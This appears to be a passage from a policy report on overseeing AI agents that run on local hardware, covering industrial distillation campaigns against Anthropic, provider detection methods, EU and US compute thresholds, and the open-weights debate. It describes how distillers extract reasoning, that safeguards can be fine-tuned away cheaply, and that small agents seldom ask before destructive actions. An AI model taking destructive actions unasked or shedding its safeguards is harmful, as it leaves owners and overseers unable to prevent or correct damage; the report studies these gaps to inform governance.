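Most of this traffic targeted the abilities that make a model useful as an agent. In Ahmad and colleagues' recordings, an attempt takes 58 to 131 turns. If MiniMax's attempts were about as long and each exchange was one turn, its 13 million exchanges would make up roughly 100,000 to 220,000 attempts. That is about as many as LogicStar and Ahmad's group used to train their coding agents.

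Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns in the requests. A prompt asking for expert data analysis looks ordinary by itself, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company used network addresses and other data attached to the requests to identify who was responsible. For Moonshot, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

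Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it published its conclusions without the underlying logs. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to a House committee, according to Defense One (2026). None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply to Anthropic's figures, but others in China did respond. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University attributes the American measures to unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models.

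The US government has mostly responded with warnings and proposals. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, 2026) describes two steps in April. A House committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The next day, the White House science office released a memo on foreign distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation by mid-October.

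*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the most detailed official accusations. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies recommend that providers look for unusual accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share what they learn with each other.

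Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as the number of reasoning tokens extracted, though Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it recognizes. 许 adds that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

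Protecting the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In Anthropic's tests, according to 许, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Even the lower score is well above Open-SWE-Agent's 61.7%. Kopiczko and colleagues found that summaries caused no such loss in their AppWorld tests, so the loss probably depends on the student and the data.

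These figures are for industrial campaigns, and making a small agent takes much less data. Kopiczko and colleagues used only 270 runs. Many developers, including Olmedo, LogicStar, and Ahmad and colleagues, also use an open-weight teacher, so no provider can detect the distillation.

A closed model's abilities could reach a local agent through an intermediate open-weight model. One of Open-SWE-Agent's teachers was MiniMax-M2.5. The advisory states that MiniMax used Claude's outputs to improve M2, an earlier model in the same series. If that is right, some of Claude's abilities may have reached a much smaller model through a second round of distillation, which Anthropic couldn't see because it didn't go through Anthropic's servers.

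### Which abilities have already left the provider's view?

The table compares the best local results for each kind of work with hosted ones.

| Kind of work | Local model | Hosted model | Does it still need a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | Ministral 3 3B: 88% | GPT-5: 98% | No |
| Controlling devices in a building | Gemma 4 12B: 95.7% | Claude Sonnet 5: 99.1% | No |
| One small refactoring | Granite 4.2 8B: 8 of 10 runs | GPT-4.1: 8 of 10 runs | No, if someone checks the result |
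| Long software tasks (DeepSWE) | Qwen3.8 27B at 2.5 bits: 41% | Claude Opus 5.5: 68% | For many tasks |
| Planning with unfamiliar tools (PlanBench-XL) | Qwen3 32B: 2.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% | Probably |

(The two DeepSWE results come from different studies. Qwen3 32B is a 2025 model, and a newer one might do much better.)

**Routine tool use** no longer needs a provider. Losing sight of it matters because the harm a tool call can do depends more on the tool than on the model's intelligence. A 3-billion-parameter model that can call a function can delete a folder or message the wrong person. Small models also seldom ask before acting, and on a home computer only the owner could find out about a destructive call.

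**Bounded coding**, such as writing short scripts or making small changes to existing programs, can also happen locally, where a provider can't check it for misuse. Even through an API, the purpose of such work is often hard to tell from a single request.

Long software tasks are only now moving to local hardware. When an agent runs one through a central API, the provider can see the goal, the intermediate results and dozens of decisions, and has time to interrupt the run. The provider loses all of this when the agent runs locally. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of the lag on consumer hardware still holds, within about a year models running at home may be able to do what only hosted models can do now, though agents may take longer.

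Users can avoid a monitored API even for work that is too hard for a laptop, by running large open-weight models on rented servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Advanced cyber abilities have therefore spread beyond closed APIs before reaching ordinary laptops.

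The same report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek would have a record of the attack only if the model had run on DeepSeek's own servers. The committee also finds that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track, partly because people can adapt and rename a downloaded model before building it into a product.

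Some of the activity that providers can no longer see is private and legitimate. Ansari notes that inspecting individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than overseeing a training run does. Someone who has an agent sort medical or legal files may choose a local model for this reason.

### Systems that mix local and hosted models

Many agents will probably use both local models and models behind a central API, since this can cut costs with little loss of quality. The API provider then has a record of only part of an agent's work, and which part depends on how the developer divides the work between the models.

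When a local helper does the routine work for a hosted model, as in Delegent or with Terminus-4B, the provider sees the goal, the plan and the final code, but learns about the helper's commands only from what the helper reports. The provider's classifier, which blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, can't block a call that a local helper makes.

In the mixed version of Kasnesis and colleagues' home-automation system, a hosted model handles only planning and coding. Its provider could therefore see a new heating rule for the building, but not a direct command to turn the heating off.

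When a system starts with a local model and calls a hosted one only if a task looks too hard, the provider gets no record of the tasks the local model finishes. When the system does pass on a task, the hosted model may need the earlier steps as context, and the provider would then have a fairly full record of that task.

Suspending an account can still be effective if the local model is weak. An agent left with only MiniCPM5 2B, which solved no DeepSWE tasks alone, would be nearly useless for long software tasks. With Qwen3.8 27B, it could continue working, but less capably. A provider's power to stop a mixed system therefore shrinks as local models improve, even if the provider still sees the same share of the work.

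### Do trained refusals survive compression?

A hosted model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers on the provider's servers check its traffic. A student trained on the model's outputs doesn't inherit those classifiers, and neither does a downloaded open-weight model.

Whether a distilled model keeps the trained refusals is less clear. Anthropic argues that models made through unauthorized distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but its February report contains no measurements of this. There is some reason to expect a loss, because developers tend to train the student only on the teacher's successful runs. A refusal doesn't count as a success, so the student may see no refusals.

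The student starts with the refusals its developer trained into it, but further training can weaken abilities it doesn't exercise, as it did mini-coder's ability to write tests. Adding refusals to the training data might protect them, much as a student's own earlier answers protected its mathematical ability in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments.

Quantization should damage refusals less than distillation does, at least at 4 bits. By the margin formula, a model that firmly refuses a request at full precision will almost always refuse it at 4 bits, but its response to borderline requests could change. Jang and colleagues and Kim measured how well quantized agents completed tasks, not what they refused, so their results don't test this prediction. Below 3 bits, where some models stop calling tools and invent their answers, there is little reason to assume that refusals remain intact.

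Deliberate changes are a bigger problem than accidental ones. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone with Zhipu's public weights could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes controls inside a model, but controls on the platform around it can remain. A local agent has no such platform unless its owner sets one up.

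## What other oversight can reach agents that run locally?

No other form of oversight reveals as much of a local agent's work as an API provider can see of a hosted agent's. The most dependable alternatives are checks made where an agent's actions take effect, such as at a bank, a newspaper or on a company network, because they work the same way whichever model is acting. Laws based on the amount of computation used in training mostly don't cover models small enough to run on a laptop.

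| Measure | Who operates it | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, an outside tester or a government | What the model can do and what it refuses |
| Model-hosting sites | The company that runs the site | Uploaded files, their descriptions and the accounts involved |
| Training-compute thresholds | A regulator | The developer's estimate of the computation used |
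| Controls at websites and services | The service the agent acts on | Logins, requests and transactions |
| Security software | The machine's owner, or an employer | Running programs, changed files and network connections |
| Preparation for harm | Possible victims | Damage once it has begun |

### Before and after release

Developers of open-weight models have to test for dangerous abilities before release because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A provider that overlooks a dangerous ability in a hosted model can still restrict the model later. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version of a US bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's deployment of a dangerous model. An emergency order like this would stop a hosted model but could come too late for an open-weight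 one, because it wouldn't stop copies already on people's laptops.

Testers also see only the model the developer is about to release, and other people will change it. For example, Olmedo's training raised Qwen3 4B's first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified more than sixfold. Testers can allow for such gains by fine-tuning the model themselves, using several harnesses and permitting many attempts, but they can't allow for teacher models that don't exist yet. Kopiczko and colleagues, for instance, greatly improved a 4-billion-parameter student using a closed model from 2026 as the teacher.

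A hosting site can scan uploads for malicious code, require users to identify themselves and remove a model. Removal works poorly once people have downloaded copies. Kim's 2.5-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B is an 8.4 GB file, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and anyone can rename a model or quantize it again before uploading it elsewhere. The site also can't observe what people do with a model after downloading it.

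European law puts the main duties for a model on its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads a model to another company's site, the provider is the developer, not the site. A model can still count as open source under the guidelines if users have to verify their identity, or if its licence restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided these rules don't discriminate unfairly.

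### How far below the threshold is a small agent?

Training a dense language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the case of mini-coder, this gives

6 × 4 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 76,000 times as many as the fine-tuning took. But the Commission's rules for this threshold also count the training of any existing weights that a developer starts from, and Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens.

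| What the count includes | Operations | Times below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 4B model on 5.5 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 76,000 |
| The same, plus generating the data with the teacher | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 61,000 |
| The same, plus pretraining the 4B model on 36 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²³ | 12 |
| Pretraining a dense 27B model on 36 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |

(The second row assumes that the teacher uses 3 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter for each token.)

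Pretraining therefore accounts for nearly all of the total, and the small agent is within a factor of 12 of the threshold. At 36 trillion tokens, a dense model would need about 46 billion parameters to cross it. That is slightly more than the 40 billion that Epoch AI calculated would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, so the EU's threshold is currently near the upper limit of consumer hardware. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters and stay below the threshold, because its training computation depends mainly on the active ones.

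### Synthetic data and modified models

If a student's training data is private, the European Commission counts the computation that generated it toward the student's total, including computation used for samples the developer threw away. If the data is public, the developer need not count that computation. Either way, the developer can leave out the computation used to train the teacher. A student may therefore gain abilities from a teacher trained with 10²⁶ operations even though none of those operations appear in the student's total. This sensibly avoids counting the same training run hundreds of times, but it makes the total a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

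A lower threshold, 10²³ operations, marks a general-purpose model. Qwen3 4B is above it, so its developer has some duties under the Act, mostly to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Qualifying open-source models are exempt from the documentation. Only developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ operations, so these duties could still apply to a small model.

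Someone who modifies a model usually takes on no duties. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its rule of thumb is that this takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Qwen3 4B, a third is 2.9 × 10²³ operations, about 2,200 times what the fine-tuning used. To reach it, a developer would have to train the model on another 12 trillion tokens. If the developer can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³, which is still about 250 times what the fine-tuning used. Quantization involves even less training, so it would almost never make someone a provider.

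The same rule would miss the removal of safeguards, the modification that worries regulators most. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that removing them from a large open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars. At LogicStar's price of about $4 an hour, $4,000 buys 1,000 hours on an H100, enough for roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations at half the chip's peak speed. For a model with systemic risk whose original training compute is unknown, the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 2,000 times higher. The Commission could still decide that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, since the one-third rule is only indicative. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

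Ansari points out that thresholds also don't count computation used after training, when a developer can improve results through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The 4-billion-parameter mini-coder, for example, solves more than twice as many problems with 100 attempts as with one.

### Would the US bills reach small models?

None of the main US bills of late 2026 targets small open-weight models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three:

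- The FRONTIER Act's July version applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications. The 4-billion-parameter model in the table is about 116 times below that, and the 27-billion one 17 times below. Stricter duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
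- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before deployment and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

Approval or testing before release would be especially valuable for open weights, because nobody can undo the release. But MONITOR is a licensing regime for advanced models, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE as a set of requirements for frontier AI. The final definitions will determine whether either could cover an unusually capable small model. If a large open-weight model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the July FRONTIER text could apply to its developer and, depending on how officials define "substantial", to someone who substantially modified it.

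An earlier bill, from 2025, explicitly covered open-source release, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that its sponsors deliberately set the threshold high enough to exclude routine commercial models. State laws are similarly limited. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators narrowed California's bill to exclude models below its compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SAFE would let states go further than federal law, so a state could in principle write rules for smaller models.

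Better training methods will make any fixed threshold less effective. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of each operation by 2.8 a year. At that rate, three years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with about 4.6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Keeping the same abilities in scope would require lowering the threshold regularly. The July version of FRONTIER authorizes officials to raise it, and under the 2025 bill Congress would have to approve any change.

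Lowering the threshold to include today's laptop models would also bring in the thousands of students, researchers and small companies that fine-tune them, and most of them have no staff to write safety frameworks or arrange audits. A regulator would have to find the few dangerous models among many harmless ones.

### Where the agent acts

A website or bank can limit an agent without knowing which model controls it. It can require confirmation before a payment, delay large transfers, restrict what a login can do and keep a record that lets staff reverse mistakes. Editors could have rejected the Iranian influence campaign's articles after checking the identities of the seven invented journalists, even if the operators had used a local model to write them. The South Korean banks could likewise have detected the break-ins from activity on their own networks.

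These controls are weaker when an agent uses its owner's account and behaves like a person. The agent may be too slow to trigger limits designed to catch rapid automated requests. On Couch's laptop, Qwen3.8 27B would take about 21 seconds to write a 200-token call. Each service also sees only its own part of a task. A shop might record a purchase and an email company a message, but neither has the whole history that an API provider would receive. These controls also don't help with harm that stays on the machine, such as a deleted folder.

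Security software can block unfamiliar programs, restrict an agent to one folder, or require the owner's approval before the agent sends data to a new address. The harness can add safeguards such as backups, automatic tests and requests for confirmation.

These protections only work if the person in charge of the machine wants them. An employer can enforce rules on a company laptop and keep logs of an agent's commands, but someone who intends to misuse an agent at home can turn the security software off. Even for a careful owner, a security program often can't distinguish a deletion the owner asked for from one the agent got wrong, because an agent runs the same commands as a programmer.

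Preparation can limit harm from agents that the other measures miss. Organizations can fix known software faults quickly, keep backups that an attacker can't reach, and practise restoring their systems. This also protects against attacks by people, so it is worth doing even if forecasts about AI are wrong. It doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as the publication of private medical records, and small organizations often can't afford it.

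Preparation also depends on knowing what has gone wrong elsewhere. The July version of FRONTIER would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what someone's local copy did. Banks, schools and other affected organizations are more likely to have evidence of what happened, so a reporting system for local agents would need to collect it from them.

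### Is controlling access only a temporary measure?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that it may be, because cheap models will eventually approach the abilities of the best ones. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading company whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on the effective computation *C*:

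loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can get below the floor of 1.7. The leading company approaches it first and gains less and less from further spending, while the cheap model keeps improving. Starting from equal budgets, the formula gives a gap that grows to 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

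Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large companies are well ahead a "governance window". During this period, regulators can focus on a few organizations, and those organizations can study powerful models and design safeguards before everyone has access. If the argument is right, access controls are worthwhile mainly because they allow time to prepare. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that later rules would need much more monitoring or new targets, such as data and algorithms.

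The argument is much stronger for predicting text than for acting as an agent. Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability, and on tasks that need several correct answers in a row, the larger model keeps its advantage for longer. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is how developers train many current agents. The argument may also fail in contests, where a slightly better attacker or defender can win most of the time. Their real-world evidence is mixed. The gap on one benchmark shrank when they compared models by price, but appeared constant or growing when they compared them by parameter count.

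### The case for concentrating on the strongest models

Dangerous new abilities usually appear first in the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Regulators can inspect those companies, and a delay of even a few months gives software makers time to repair faults before more people can exploit them. Local models also remain well behind on long software tasks. On this view, it is reasonable for a law to leave out laptops so that regulators can use their limited staff where the worst outcomes are most likely.

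Even without a monitored API, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and most users would have to rent it. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. These checks suit long training runs better than the huge number of small requests that agents make. They could still reach people who run the strongest open-weight models on rented servers, but not people who run models on their own laptops.

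This position depends on concentration, which may not last long enough. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an open-weight model was only about five months behind Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. Hashim and colleagues note that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. That is longer than Epoch AI's estimated lag between frontier models and those that run on consumer graphics cards, so local models could match today's frontier before those measures took effect.

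### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights can accept that some misuse will go unmonitored and still think the benefits are worth it. A local model can keep medical records or confidential code private, and it lets a security team keep working if a provider suspends its account. Wider access also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use a technology that many people depend on. Gundlach and colleagues list shared productivity gains and more widely distributed power among the likely benefits of cheap, capable models, but they also list the risk that individuals will gain dangerous abilities such as bioweapon design.

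Open models have already benefited research substantially. Jang and colleagues could count the extra failed calls that quantization caused, and Rakhsha and colleagues could compare models of four sizes, because anyone could download the models. The European Commission cites contributions to research as one reason for the EU's exemptions for open models, along with innovation, economic growth and the transparency that published weights provide. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

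This position is most persuasive for models whose possible harms are limited or easy to reverse. It is much less so for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, because the harm from one release could outweigh many ordinary benefits and the developer couldn't take the model back. The privacy argument also doesn't require every model to be open. A 12-billion-parameter model that controls a building's devices well gives its owner privacy but lacks the abilities that most concern regulators.

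### Where the positions disagree about facts

Much of the disagreement is over how long local models take to catch up with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates 6 to 12 months for models that run on a consumer graphics card, but that estimate doesn't cover agents, whose lag may be longer. A shorter lag favours spending on preparation now, since it leaves testing and access controls less time to work.

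If local models always trail the newest models by a year, they eventually gain every ability, but defenders who use the newest models stay a year ahead. Defenders lose that lead if the gap in ability closes.

The other dispute is whether serious harm requires frontier ability, which depends on the harm. Deleting someone's files or writing misleading articles doesn't require it, but cyberattacks are less clear. Qwen3.8 27B can often reproduce known software faults, which could help someone attack systems that their owners haven't updated. That doesn't show that the model can find new faults or carry out a whole attack.

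This is also a legal question under the July text of FRONTIER, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with certain weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once a downloadable model offers the same help, a frontier developer could argue that its model no longer adds to the risk. To resolve such arguments, researchers would need to give local and frontier agents the same harm-related tasks and the same number of attempts, in secure conditions, and measure how much the stronger model adds.
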